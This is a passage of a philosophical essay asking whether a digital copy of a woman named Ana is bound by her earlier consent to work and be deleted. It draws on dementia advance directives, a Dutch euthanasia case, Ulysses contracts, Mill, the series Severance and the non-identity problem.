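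Even a strong defence of advance directives leaves the copy free to revoke her earlier consent. *New VSED Advance Directive* (2025) defends instructions to withhold food and drink in late dementia. It includes an argument that a patient who reaches for a glass of water hasn't revoked her directive, because she would have to understand what she was revoking and that she was revoking it. The copy meets both conditions, since she remembers reading the form and can point to the clause she objects to.

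English law has a similar rule. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance decision applies only when the person has lost the capacity to decide, and she can withdraw it at any time before then. *Interrogating the limits of precedent autonomy* (2025) points out that a competent adult may refuse food, fluids and pain relief today, but the Act's code of practice appears to stop her from refusing basic care in advance. The article argues for giving people more control. Even so, these decisions are all refusals of care, whereas Ana gave a firm permission to put her to work.

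### The "someone else" problem

The copy could also deny that she is Ana. Philosophers have made a similar argument on behalf of dementia patients. If psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time, and the disease destroys enough of it, then the woman who signed the advance directive no longer exists, and her instructions have no more authority over this patient than over any other.

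Allen Buchanan argued in 1988 that surviving should require only a modest amount of psychological continuity, partly because promises, contracts and punishment all depend on people lasting a long time. By that standard, most patients are still the person who signed the advance directive. If a disease is so destructive that the signer no longer exists, what remains is probably not a person, so the directive doesn't control another person's life. In a 1990 book, Buchanan and Dan Brock compared the signer's authority over such a successor to a property right, like the say people have over their own corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extending this right to a conscious being is controversial.

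David DeGrazia, who named the "someone else problem" in a 1999 article, rejects the idea that a human being who loses personhood ceases to exist. Perhaps people are essentially something simpler, such as conscious minds, in which case Margo could lose everything that made her a person and still be Margo. The directive would then be her own, but Dworkin and his critics would still disagree about whether to follow it.

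Jeff McMahan takes a middle position. He accepts that Margo still exists, but thinks people's special concern for their own futures should weaken as their psychological connections to those futures weaken. Yet he sides with the earlier, rational self when the patient is no longer a person. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* objects that these views conflict, because if the patient is only weakly connected to the signer, the directive should have only weak authority over her.

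None of this helps the firm. Buchanan and Brock's property right covers only a successor who is no longer a person, and they accept that running the affairs of a successor who is still a person would violate her rights. The copy can remember, argue and refuse, so she is as much a person as Ana. If the firm denied that, it would have little need for signed consent. DeGrazia's answer shows at most that a later self can be the one who signed, and the judge has already accepted that the copy is.

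Ordinary people may give a patient's current wishes more weight than the philosophers do. Earp, Latham and Tobia (2020) studied how valid people think a directive is after a brain disease has changed the person who wrote it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Advanced Care & Aging* (2022) describes a larger experiment by Earp, Hannikainen, Dale and Latham, using a case from the classic debates about directives. Participants who thought the patient was still her "true self" tended to set aside her earlier instructions in favour of what she wanted now.

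This is the opposite of what someone worried about the someone-else problem would expect, since on that view the directive binds the patient only if she is still the same person. The participants seem to have reasoned that a patient who is still herself is still entitled to decide. If people think about copies the same way, the manager's argument that the copy really is Ana strengthens the copy's claim to change her mind.

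### A death in The Hague

In 2016, a geriatrician at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. Buijsen's *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* recounts that the woman's mother had developed dementia fairly young and spent many years in a nursing home, and that the woman was determined not to go the same way. Soon after her own diagnosis, she signed a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, but while she was still somewhat competent. In January 2015 she changed it to ask for euthanasia "when I consider the time right". She often said at home that she wanted to die, but always added "but not now".

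After she moved into the home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the directive. When the doctor asked the woman if she wanted to die, she answered several times that it hadn't got that bad yet. The doctor secretly put a sedative in her coffee so she wouldn't resist. The woman pulled back when the drip went in. She woke while the doctor was injecting the first drug and tried to sit up. Her family helped hold her down so the doctor could finish.

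Dutch law allows a written request to replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express her will. The committee that reviews euthanasia cases found that the doctor had broken the rules, because the two versions of the directive conflicted and the doctor should have stopped when the patient resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the doctor, objecting that she said she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said no, and that she had not tried to discuss the plan with the patient. An appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning.

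The criminal court cleared the doctor in September 2019. It held that she had no duty to ask a patient with such severe dementia whether she still wanted to die. The court reasoned that if the directive applied only while the patient could choose the moment herself, it would have been only notice of a later request.

The prosecutors accepted the verdict, but the procurator general took both the criminal and disciplinary cases to the Supreme Court to get guidance for future cases. In April 2020, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the criminal court's reasoning. It held that doctors may interpret a directive using what else they know about the patient's intentions, and may sedate a patient in advance if she is likely to behave unpredictably. Buijsen adds that, in the court's view, what a patient says after losing the ability to form a will doesn't automatically withdraw her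 request. The court also set aside the disciplinary warning, but it explained in *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* that such rulings have no legal consequences for the people involved.

The ruling permits doctors to act on a directive but doesn't oblige them to. The patient must also be suffering unbearably, and what she says or does may still show that her condition isn't the one she had in mind when she signed. Above all, the court considered a patient who could no longer form and express a will. It did not decide that an earlier wish can override the refusal of someone who can still do so. Buijsen complains that the judges never mentioned the rights to life and to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and so didn't explain how the Dutch rules fit with those rights.

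Many experts would be more cautious than the court. *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* (De Boer, Coers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a panel of Dutch and Belgian specialists. Eighty-two per cent agreed that a patient's present wish to live, however inarticulate, should take precedence over her written request for euthanasia. All nine medical panellists agreed, but only four of the seven lawyers did. Some panellists objected that this would make the directive an "empty shell". Doctors interviewed for *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026) were also divided. One thought a directive merely confirmed that a wish had lasted, while another treated a clear directive as the request itself.

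The dispute over whether earlier consent binds a patient with advanced dementia exists because it is so hard to tell what the patient wants now. That difficulty doesn't arise when a copy says she no longer wants to process invoices.

### Self-binding contracts

Psychiatry is a closer comparison for the firm, because a person in a manic episode may argue fluently that she is fine and refuse treatment. In a self-binding directive, she asks doctors in advance to override that refusal. People often call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. In Denner's retelling, he had his sailors plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released.

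Many people who might use such directives like the idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people on a British charity's mailing list. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought it was a good idea for others to follow a person's advance plan even if that person no longer agreed with it during an episode. True support may be lower, because only about 6 per cent of the mailing list completed the survey and the question opened with the statement that some people thought this was a good idea.

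Their reasons are more useful here than the percentage. Of the 463 supporters whose explanations the researchers analysed, 89 per cent said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Among the 65 opponents, 40 per cent thought that their thinking during an episode could be valid. Many on both sides based their view on whether the person refusing treatment could still think clearly.

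Many of the respondents also knew from experience what they were agreeing to, whereas Ana had never been a copy. Sixty-two per cent of those who gave reasons had been in hospital for their mental health, and about a third had been compulsorily detained.

Some doctors want people who receive pig organs to be monitored for life, because an animal virus might spread from them to others. Denner considers whether a Ulysses contract could stop these patients from dropping out. He argues that it couldn't, because nobody expects them to go through a period of irrationality. They are agreeing to long-term treatment, and may later have good reasons to change their minds. Ana's consent probably isn't a Ulysses contract either, since a backlog of invoices is a weaker reason to bind someone than the risk of an epidemic.

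Ana could have written a clause that did resemble one. Because a copy might wake up disoriented and beg to be switched off, Ana could reasonably have asked the firm to calm the copy down, explain where she was, and ask her again in an hour. A copy who panicked in the first few minutes would have little ground for complaint if the firm followed that instruction. But the clause would justify only a short delay, and the firm would have to accept whatever the copy said when she was calm.

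### Mill on selling oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, even if he does so voluntarily. Mill generally opposed interfering with people's choices about their own lives, but he held that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". He thought we should respect someone's choice for the sake of his liberty, and treat it as evidence that he finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later liberty in one act. He can't leave afterwards, so his staying is no evidence that he can bear it.

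Ana's form covers only 1,000 hours, but that is all the time the copy will ever have, because the firm deletes her at the end. She also can't leave the computer before then. The firm might call a few weeks of dull work a temporary job, as it would be for Ana, but relative to the copy's remaining life, the contract is about as total as the one Mill had in mind.

Mill also doubted that milder contracts should be completely binding, unless they concerned money or money's worth. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he argued that we usually trust people to judge their own interests because they have experience of them. That reason disappears when someone makes a decision before having the experience and can't reverse it afterwards. Ana made her decision before she had any experience of being a copy.

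Researchers who implant devices in people's brains now face a version of this problem. Volunteers may sign a form agreeing to have the device removed when the trial ends. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) describe Patient R, a woman whose implant warned her of epileptic seizures. When she had to give it up against her will, she said she had lost a part of herself. Another volunteer, who learned to control a robotic arm, stopped thinking "I move the robotic arm" and began thinking "I moved my arm".

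Zhao and Lin argue that a volunteer's consent can be valid when she signs and still not settle whether surgeons may remove the device years later. They don't think an unfamiliar experience is enough to show this, since illness and childbirth also change people in ways they can't foresee. Their argument depends on the device having become part of how the person acts. Similarly, Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, concludes that there are reasons to honour many directives even if dementia is a transformative experience. So the copy can't set aside the earlier consent just by saying that being a copy turned out to be strange.

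Zhao and Lin also consider whether the volunteer's form could work like an advance directive. They reply that directives don't generally bind someone who is competent and has changed her mind, and that needing a device she once agreed to give up doesn't make her incompetent. That reply applies to the copy whether or not she has changed deeply.

Most armies, however, won't let a volunteer resign in the middle of an enlistment, even if he is sane and had no idea what combat was like. This is the firm's best example, because earlier consent seems to bind a competent adult who objects. People who defend the rule usually appeal to national defence and to the danger other soldiers would face if he left. Those reasons have little to do with his having signed, and governments short of soldiers have often conscripted people who signed nothing. The firm has no comparable emergency, since a late invoice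 doesn't put anyone's life at risk. A copy handling emergency calls, by contrast, might have to stay until someone took over.

### How the copy differs from the patient

The copy is competent when she objects, which is enough to take her outside the usual case for directives and Ulysses contracts. The firm also controls the conditions that keep her competent. It could run her without rest until she was too confused to argue, then claim that Monday's Ana must speak for her. Doing so wouldn't give the firm the right to rely on her earlier consent, just as a hospital wouldn't gain the right to rely on a patient's signature by drugging her to stop her from revoking it.

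The copy's burden also falls on her alone. Ulysses strained at the ropes himself, and he was the one who heard the song and sailed on. A woman with bipolar disorder who asks for treatment in advance has to endure the hospital, but she may get her savings and her marriage out of it. When she recovers, she can rewrite the directive if the last stay was worse than she expected. Ana's copy does the typing while the woman at home has the money. Even if both of them are Ana, the copy can't spend any of it, and after hour 1,000 nobody who has done the work will be left to revise the form. (In *Severance*, Helly runs into the same problem when her outside self refuses to let her resign.)

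This weakens the signature as evidence. Mill trusted people's choices partly because someone who chooses a thing for himself probably expects to be able to bear it. Ana expected to spend the evening at home, so her choice shows only that she could bear having copies do the typing.

A directive also governs the care of one patient, whereas the firm wants one signature to bind ten people for 10,000 hours. If each copy is Ana, each has Ana's power to withdraw, and one who refuses speaks only for herself. The firm can't use the fact that the other nine are still typing to override her refusal. But her refusal is evidence about how the others are doing, because they all started from the same scan and are doing the same work. If the firm learns at hour 50 that the job has become unbearable for one, it has good reason to ask the others how they are.

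Copying also lets the firm bring back the earlier self, which Margo's doctors can't do. It could start another copy from Tuesday's file, tell her about the refusal, and ask whether she had meant the form to be final. If she said yes, her answer would be excellent evidence of what Ana intended on Monday, but it wouldn't show that the refusing copy is still bound, because that copy once had the same intention and has since given it up. The new copy hasn't typed any invoices, and neither copy is a continuation of the other. The firm could repeat this every morning and always get a newly started copy who agreed with it, much as Acevedo's operators could always replace a copy who had changed his mind.

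### The copy at hour 50

So the copy may stop, even if she is Ana and signed with full understanding. Her refusal takes effect when she makes it, so it doesn't make the first 50 hours wrong, at least if the form was valid. If the firm suspects that she is confused, it may take a little time to check. It can also reasonably ask her to hand over the file she is working on. Mill thought that someone who has encouraged others to rely on her has obligations to them, even if she is free to back out. Giving a few minutes' notice would be a modest way to meet those obligations.

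The form also provides for deletion, but that doesn't entitle the firm to delete the copy as soon as she stops working. Zhao and Lin argue that a volunteer who leaves a brain implant study hasn't thereby agreed to have the device removed, and should be able to keep it. Likewise, a copy who stops typing has withdrawn from the work but hasn't asked to die. She can withdraw her consent to deletion at hour 1,000 for the same reason that she can withdraw her consent to hour 51. If she does, the firm will still have a person on its computer, and it has no plan for her.

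On this view, the firm paid for 10,000 hours of work but gets only as much as the copies are willing to do. It might give up the claim that the copy is Ana, since the copy's right to change her mind depends on that claim. But then it must explain how Ana could consent on someone else's behalf.

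## Can one person consent for another? The innies of Severance

If the copy isn't Ana, the firm has to show that Ana had the authority to sign for someone else. Parents, for example, can consent to operations for their children. *Severance* is a good test because its employees seem to create a person who shares their body and remembers nothing of the decision, and they collect the wages for that person's work.

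The employer is Lumon Industries, a biotechnology company that the Eagan family controls. Its surgeons put a chip in an employee's brain, and the chip switches between two sets of memories depending on where she is. Above ground she is her "outie", who knows her family and her past. When the lift reaches the basement, her "innie", who knows only the office, takes over. As far as the innie can tell, she steps into the lift at the end of the day and straight out the next morning, so she never leaves. Apple TV has shown two seasons, and a third was in production in August 2026, according to SuperHeroHype's *Adam Scott Has Amazing News for Severance Fans After That Long Wait* (2026).

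### Helly tries to resign

In the opening scene, as Herring recounts in *The secret at the heart of Severance*, a voice asks an unconscious woman who she is, and she wakes unable to answer. She is the innie called Helly. Her new colleagues show her a video, recorded about two hours earlier, in which her outie reads a statement that Severance Wiki's *Severance Procedure* gives in full. The outie says she has chosen severance "of my own free accord". She consents to surgeons splitting her memories, and accepts that she won't remember the outside world while she is on the severed floor, or her work after she leaves it. She also understands that the change is irreversible.

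A reviewer for TV Obsessive is tempted to say that this meets a fairly robust standard of informed consent. That is probably right for the woman in the video. She is Helena Eagan, the chief executive's daughter, who had the operation to prove its merits to the board, investors, politicians and the public, according to The A.V. Club's *Severance season 1 finale recap*. In a promotional film transcribed in Severance Wiki's *Helly*, she says she couldn't ask her employees to do something she wouldn't do herself. Few people can know more about severance than she does. But in her consent statement she talks only about what she will be able to remember, and never mentions that someone might wake up in the basement and want to leave.

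Nobody else at the recording speaks up for that person either. In The Hastings Center's *Popular Culture and Bioethics*, Anna Wexler notes that a Lumon employee takes Helly's consent and a Lumon surgeon implants a Lumon chip. She asks whether consent to an employer's brain implant would need outside review. American transplant hospitals already must give every living donor an independent advocate, because the surgeons also want the organ for somebody else.

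Helly tries to leave on her first day. Metawitches' *Severance Season 1 Episode 2* (2022) recounts how the second episode shows this from her outie's side. When Helly runs through an exit door into a stairwell, her outie takes over, finds a supervisor called Milchick waiting and lets him send her back in. This happens three times, and on the third she comes through so fast that she falls over. Her outie asks, "I don't want to be in there, do I?" and Milchick tells her she is learning that she does.

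On her next working day, after a weekend she didn't notice passing, Helly asks if she can quit. Mark, who runs her department, explains that she can request it, but her outie will decide, and outies nearly always refuse. He warns her that quitting would in effect kill her, since she exists only at work. She writes a resignation note to her outie anyway and runs for the lift, which detects the writing and sets off an alarm.

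In the fourth episode, described in Severance Wiki's *The You You Are*, Milchick punishes Helly by making her read out an apology 1,072 times before he accepts that she means it. She then threatens to cut off her fingers unless her managers let her film a request to her outie. They agree, and Helly takes the disc up in the lift. An instant later, as it seems to her, she is back with the reply. "I am a person," her outie says. "You are not." The outie adds that she makes the decisions, that the request is denied, and that if Helly damages her fingers, she will keep Helly alive long enough to regret it. Helly tries to hang herself in the lift. She survives, and her outie sends her back to work.

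By this point Helena has heard the request from Helly herself and knows that Helly would rather die than carry on. Her consent is about as well informed as consent can be, and she renews it every morning. It is still hard to believe that her consent settles what Lumon may do to Helly.

### Whether the choice affects only the chooser

Mark's outie defends severance to activists who want to ban it. When they call it forced labour, he asks one activist whether the activist is a captive too, since his past self chose to walk him down there to insult people. Kreuder (2022), in *"Severance," Identity and Work*, gives a more general version of this argument. In this version, people should be free to make choices that affect only themselves, and severance is such a choice. At best, it is like wearing a uniform, a condition of the job that an employee can reject by quitting. At worst, it is like other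 elective operations that make other people uncomfortable but are none of their business.

This argument requires the innie and the outie to be one person, as animalism implies. Kreuder replies with a case of Parfit's in which a surgeon puts a chip in a patient's brain and presses a series of buttons, each replacing more of the patient's memories with Napoleon's, until only Napoleon's are left. The patient's body has survived, but the patient seems to be gone. If memory matters this much, the severed employee has probably created a new person, and the choice is no longer hers alone. Jeremy Davis, in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, also thinks we must see innies and outies as different people, because they have separate memories, desires, relationships and ideas of who they are.

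But an innie differs less from her outie than Napoleon does from Kreuder. One employee can't remember her name or the colour of her mother's eyes but remembers that Delaware is a state. Helly speaks the same language as Helena and is just as stubborn. Some patients lose most of the memories of their own lives, and we don't usually conclude that they have become different people. If such a patient had taken out a mortgage before losing her memory, the bank would still expect her to pay it.

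But the liberty argument fails even if an innie is only an outie with amnesia. Suppose the patient had also booked a facelift, and after the accident she doesn't want it. No surgeon could go ahead on the strength of the old form. Likewise, if Helly and Helena are one woman, then that woman has asked to resign. Lumon can't treat Helena's signature as Helly's own while treating Helly's resignation as a request from somebody else. (The activist Mark argues with can simply walk home.)

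Lumon could reply that the woman keeps changing her mind back. Helena walks back into work every day, while Ana's copy at hour 50 has no one who will walk her back in tomorrow. On the animalist's view, one woman runs out through the stairwell door and walks back in three times in a few minutes. That is strange, but the usual rule still applies. When other people do something to a person's body, what counts is whether she is willing while they are doing it. Someone who asks a friend every evening to drag her out of bed for a run, but tells him every morning to go away, may stay in bed, even if she is annoyed with herself later. Lumon would likewise have to open the door whenever Helly asked, even if she then did very little work.

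Manninen, on the Blog of the APA, compares the dispute over Helly's resignation to the conflict between a patient's living will and what she wants once she has dementia. In both cases, the two sets of wishes concern the same body. But the patient's earlier self can no longer be consulted, whereas Helena can answer Helly the same evening, and neither she nor Helly has lost the capacity to decide.

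Manninen also thinks that by the end of the second season most of the characters have come to accept something like Locke's view. One storyline in that season suggests why. Helena goes down to the severed floor with her own memories and pretends to be Helly, and Mark's innie, who is in love with Helly, sleeps with Helena. An animalist can object to the deception, but would have to say that Mark was mistaken only about what the woman remembered. Mark and Helly think he was mistaken about who she was. Theirs is surely the more natural description of whom he agreed to sleep with.

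### Childbirth and the dentist

Severance is also used outside the office. In the first season, Mark's sister Devon stays at a retreat for expectant mothers and talks to Gabby Arteta, a senator's wife in a nearby cabin. When they meet again in a park, Gabby doesn't recognize her. Devon suspects that Gabby had herself severed so that she wouldn't experience the birth, and the second season shows that one of the retreat's cabins switches severed people to their innies. Lumon has also imprisoned Mark's wife Gemma, whom he believes to be dead, and severed her many times. One of her innies experiences only visits to the dentist, and another only writes thank-you notes.

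Childbirth at first seems to make the liberty argument more attractive. Doctors often give patients a sedative for unpleasant procedures such as colonoscopies. It leaves a patient awake enough to answer questions or complain, but stops her from remembering any of it. Nobody thinks the drug creates a second patient who never agreed to the procedure. It seems a woman may choose to forget a night of labour, just as she may choose to forget a colonoscopy.

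The sedative, however, only stops her from remembering the procedure later. During it she still knows her name and why she is there, and if she says "stop", she is taking back consent that she remembers giving. Severance also blocks memories of the past. Gabby's innie may wake up in labour without remembering that she wanted a child, and when it is over, somebody else takes the baby home. Even if she and Gabby are the same person, she doesn't have Gabby's reasons for going through labour to help her bear it.

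### The two Marks

For nearly two seasons, Mark's outie never asks his innie for anything. He underwent severance to escape his grief for Gemma during working hours. In the second-season finale, he knows that she is alive but needs his innie's help to get her out, because only the innie is awake on the severed floor. The two exchange camcorder recordings in a cabin at the birthing retreat, where crossing the threshold switches him from one to the other. The Ringer's *'Severance' Season 2 Finale Recap* (2025) reproduces much of what they say.

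The outie apologises for the nightmare he has put his innie through. The innie says nightmare is the wrong word, because he and his friends have found ways to feel whole, and "it's all we have, and we don't want it to end". Rescuing Gemma is meant to bring Lumon down, and Lumon's fall would probably end every innie on the floor. The outie offers reintegration, a procedure that merges the two sets of memories, so they can share one life. The innie points out that the outie has lived about twenty times as long, so the merged man would be mostly the outie. The innie would also lose Helly, whom the outie has just called "Heleny". The outie asks the innie to trust him, and the innie refuses.

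The innie later brings Gemma to the exit anyway, but he doesn't follow her through it, because his outie would take over on the other side and he might never wake up again. He runs back to Helly, leaving Gemma calling for her husband in the stairwell. By the symmetry argument, neither Mark may decide what happens to the other's life. The innie has a better excuse than his outie did, since he is trying to stay alive, but he has still taken their body without the outie's consent, much as the outie once put it to work without the innie's.

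Another employee, Dylan, gets more respect from his outie. Manninen describes the outie as denying Dylan's request to resign. The outie's letter is extremely rude, but The Ringer reports that it leaves Dylan the option to go. The outie also admits that he likes knowing Dylan is there. This is the only reply in the series so far in which an outie treats a resignation as the innie's own decision.

### What a parent may agree to

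After the camcorder exchange, Mark's outie complains that his innie is "a fucking child" who won't listen. The Ringer answers that being two years old doesn't make the innie a child. But Lumon needs the outie's comparison for its defence, because if innies are separate people, an outie's signature could cover them only as proxy consent, which one person gives on behalf of another.

Parents have this power because small children can't judge for themselves and somebody has to. They also have a duty to use it for the child's benefit. A father may let surgeons remove his daughter's appendix, but he may not sell her kidney. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the United States Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a woman who had broken the state's child labour laws by letting her nine-year-old niece and ward sell religious magazines in the street. The court said that parents may be free to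 make martyrs of themselves but not of their children.

Courts sometimes allow a proxy to agree to something that mainly helps another person. In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), a Kentucky court let surgeons take a kidney from Jerry Strunk, a man of 27 with the mental age of a young child, to save his brother Tommy. The court allowed this only after finding that Jerry depended on Tommy and would suffer badly if Tommy died. The judges may have been too generous to the family, but they felt obliged to find a benefit to Jerry. Tommy's need for the kidney and their mother's consent were not enough.

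An outie would find it hard to meet this standard, because she gets the salary, the evenings and the weekends while the innie does the work. Licon, in *To Thine Own Selves Be True*, describes this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, which can arise when one party makes decisions on another's behalf and their interests differ. A banker, for example, might pick the investments that pay her the most commission. Professional ethics and the law impose duties on such people because the temptation is obvious. Severance makes the temptation worse, since the outie can't remember what the innie goes through as a result of her decision. Licon thinks outies have good reason not to find out, because finding out would damage their opinion of themselves.

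The outie could argue that the innie shares in the salary, because it feeds and houses the body they both use. But feeding someone doesn't make you her benefactor if you live off her work. California law entitles child actors to more than food and housing. The state passed a law to protect them after the parents of Jackie Coogan, a star of silent films, spent most of his earnings, and employers there must now put 15 per cent of a child actor's gross pay into a trust. Lumon's innies receive only perks such as finger traps, melon and the occasional waffle party.

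Severance might be easier to defend if the outie did it for the innie's sake, or at least considered the innie's interests. Licon mentions Burt, an older employee with religious motives, whose husband explains in the second season that Burt hoped an innocent innie might get into heaven even if he couldn't. Though unusual, this is a reason a guardian might have. Licon also imagines a spy who undergoes severance so that nobody can force secrets out of her, an arrangement both selves might endorse on reflection. He thinks what matters is whether the outie treats the innie as a stakeholder or a tool.

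Even a devoted guardian would soon lose the authority to consent for an innie. If doctors can't wake a patient, they may ask her family for consent, but once she is awake and thinking clearly they have to ask her. American rules on research generally require a child's own agreement as well as her parents' once she is old enough to give it. Helly can follow an argument within minutes of waking on the conference table. At most, Helena's proxy consent could cover the operation and those first few minutes. After that, Lumon would need consent from Helly, who refuses to give it.

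Ana couldn't consent as her copies' guardian either. She profited from their work, which would disqualify her, and when they woke up on Tuesday they were as capable of running their own affairs as she was, so they didn't need a guardian.

### The innie would not exist otherwise

Besides his objection about consent, Davis argues that it is wrong to create people whose lives will lack autonomy and not be worth living, and that severance does this. Innies can't leave, have no leisure and can hardly keep a friendship going, because a colleague who resigns is gone for good. He calls the innie "a kind of slave" to the outie.

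Davis wrote this after the first season, and he grants that some innies seem happy. Ms. Casey, the innie who runs the office's counselling sessions, says her life has been 107 hours long, but she still has favourite memories of it (Severance Wiki, *What's for Dinner? (Transcript)*). In the finale, Mark's innie wants his life to go on. It is risky to argue that people's lives aren't worth living when they say otherwise.

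If the innies' lives are worth living, Lumon has a much stronger defence. Helena could argue that she hasn't harmed Helly, because Helly wouldn't exist if Helena hadn't signed.

This is a version of the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living. Parfit's example is a girl of 14 who decides to have a baby and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life. People tell her that she should have waited for her child's sake. But if she had waited, she would have had a different child, so it is hard to see how waiting could have been better for this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* stresses that the puzzle isn't confined to parents. In an example from *Persons in Prospect*, people in the twenty-second century have to read by candlelight because we waste so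 much now. Yet if we had turned our thermostats down, different couples would have conceived at different times, and those people would never have been born.

According to Hurley and Weinberg (2015), Parfit argues that people in this position would consent to the acts that led to their existence, and so would waive any complaint about them. Hurley and Weinberg reply that this confuses consent with being glad afterwards. Suppose a careless driver breaks a woman's leg, and she later marries the doctor who sets it. She may be glad that the accident happened, but she never consented to it and can still sue the driver. Similarly, the fact that Mark's innie is glad to be alive doesn't mean that he agreed to the terms.

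Gregory Kavka described a case close to Lumon's. In "The Paradox of Future Individuals" (1982), he imagines a couple who don't plan to have children, living in a society where slavery is legal. A slaveholder offers them $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over to him as a slave. They accept because they want to buy a yacht. The child's life will be worth living, and the child would never have existed without the bargain, so the couple seem to have made no one worse off.

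Nearly everyone thinks the couple act wrongly. Kavka's explanation is that they misuse their power to create people. He extended Kant's ban on treating people merely as a means so that it also forbids creating them merely as a means. He also thought it generally wrong to create a person whose life will be seriously short of the things that usually make life valuable. Magnusson (2018), in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, defends the related view that even if parents don't harm a child by having her in terrible conditions, they may wrong her if those conditions fall below a minimum standard of decency that all children have a right to.

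An outie resembles Kavka's couple, with a salary in place of the yacht. Two differences count in her favour, but neither weakens the innie's complaint. She gives up a third of her day, during which, as Kreuder says, she no longer exists. She also may not realise that she is creating anybody. Michigan Public's *The 'Severance' finale asks* (2025) remarks that the outies don't seem to grasp that Lumon's procedure may have produced a new form of life. Mark's outie had that excuse when he signed up, but not after he and his innie talked by camcorder.

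### Whether parents do the same thing

This argument may prove too much, because no child agrees to be born. Every child will face illness, grief and eventually death because of a decision two other people made, often for their own happiness. If nobody may impose such burdens without consent, ordinary parents seem to have acted wrongly, as Helena did.

Seana Shiffrin takes this worry seriously in "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999). She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island but can't visit or contact them. He flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. Most land safely, but one breaks a man's arm. The injured man admits that he is better off overall, since he can keep the gold. Shiffrin thinks the rich man has still wronged him and owes him an apology and compensation for the arm.

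She contrasts this with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious man's arm to pull him out of danger. The rescuer acts permissibly, because we may sometimes harm someone without his consent to save him from a greater harm. We may not do so just to give him a bonus. Creating a person is like dropping the gold, because nobody is harmed by not being created. On Shiffrin's view, parents impose serious burdens on their children without consent, even when the children's lives are good.

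Shiffrin thinks that having children is morally more hazardous than people suppose, and that parents take on heavy responsibilities by doing it, perhaps including liability to the child in court. She doesn't conclude, as a few philosophers do, that it is always wrong. Someone who finds her view too strong could reject her gold case, or say that the goods of an ordinary life differ from a windfall. But a defender of Lumon gains very little by pointing to parents, since on Shiffrin's view parents owe their children a great deal because they created them without their consent.

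The outie could instead claim a parent's rights. *Creating human beings* argues that people have a right to decide to have children without interference, which follows from other rights, such as the right to control their own bodies. An outie can say much the same about brain surgery. But even if nobody should stop her from having the operation, that doesn't entitle her to confine the innie or keep the innie's wages, just as a mother's right to have children doesn't entitle her to do these things to her grown-up daughter.

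### What wrongs the innie after she wakes

Lumon's defence justifies, at most, creating Helly. Once she exists, Lumon and Helena make new decisions about her every day, and most of them have nothing to do with whether she comes into existence. Milchick can't justify making her read an apology 1,072 times by saying that she would never have lived if he had stopped at ten. Similarly, if a farmer has a daughter because he wants help with the milking, he has no right to stop her from moving to the city when she is twenty, even though she wouldn't exist if he hadn't wanted the help.

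This is also why ordinary parents are easier to defend than outies. They raise a child who will take charge of her own life, and they have to let her. An innie can work for decades without getting any closer to being allowed to leave.

Lumon doesn't have to keep Helly on the severed floor to keep her alive. She normally loses consciousness when she leaves, so Lumon could argue that, unlike the farmer's daughter, she can't live anywhere else. But in the first-season finale, the innies use a control that wakes them in the outside world, and Helly finds herself at a party for the Eagans, where she tells the guests how miserable innies are. In the second season, Lumon takes the team to a snowy forest. The company could give innies daylight, a night's sleep and a weekend whenever it liked.

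Perhaps Helena would never have agreed to severance if it had meant giving up her weekends to her innie. If so, Helly exists only because Helena expected to confine her. But it isn't permissible to carry out a plan to mistreat someone just because she owes her life to it. Similarly, Kavka's couple would never have had a child without the slaveholder's money, but it doesn't follow that they have to hand the child over when she is born, or that she has to stay with the slaveholder if they do.

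It is less clear what the outie owes her innie instead. She had the body to herself for thirty years, and it would be a lot to ask her to give up half her remaining life to someone she didn't know she was creating. Davis asks whether an outie who realises what she has done should resign, but notes that this would kill an innocent person who may not want to die. Helly asked her outie to resign, while Mark's innie begged to go on living, so no single policy could be right for both. At the least, an outie should find out what her innie wants, improve the conditions of the job, and not overrule a request to leave.

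Ana's firm is in the same position as Lumon. The ten copies wouldn't exist without Monday's form, and their first 50 hours may have been worth living. That might answer a copy who complained about being started, but not one who complains about hour 51, because she is already running and the firm could let her stop typing without switching her off. Since Ana couldn't agree to the later hours on her behalf, the firm can only argue that the copy agreed to them herself.

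## Has the copy itself agreed? Pantheon, Permutation City and the terms of a copy's work

If a copy freely agrees to work, her agreement counts whichever theory of identity is correct. If she is Ana, she can replace Monday's decision with a new one. If she is somebody else, the claim against being kept at the desk is hers, so she can waive it. A judge who found that she had agreed to hour 51 therefore wouldn't have to choose between Lewis's and Olson's theories.

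Her agreement covers only herself, though, so the firm would have to ask all ten copies. Her agreement also can't cover the decision to start her, because nobody can ask her until she is running.

Typing for 50 hours doesn't prove that the copy agreed, though the manager might say it does. She remembered signing Monday's form and may have thought it left her no choice. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), police told a woman that they had a warrant to search her house, and she let them in. The United States Supreme Court held that the prosecution couldn't call this consent, because she had only given way to a claim of legal authority. If the copy typed only because she thought she had to, her typing doesn't show consent either.

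### David Kim's scan

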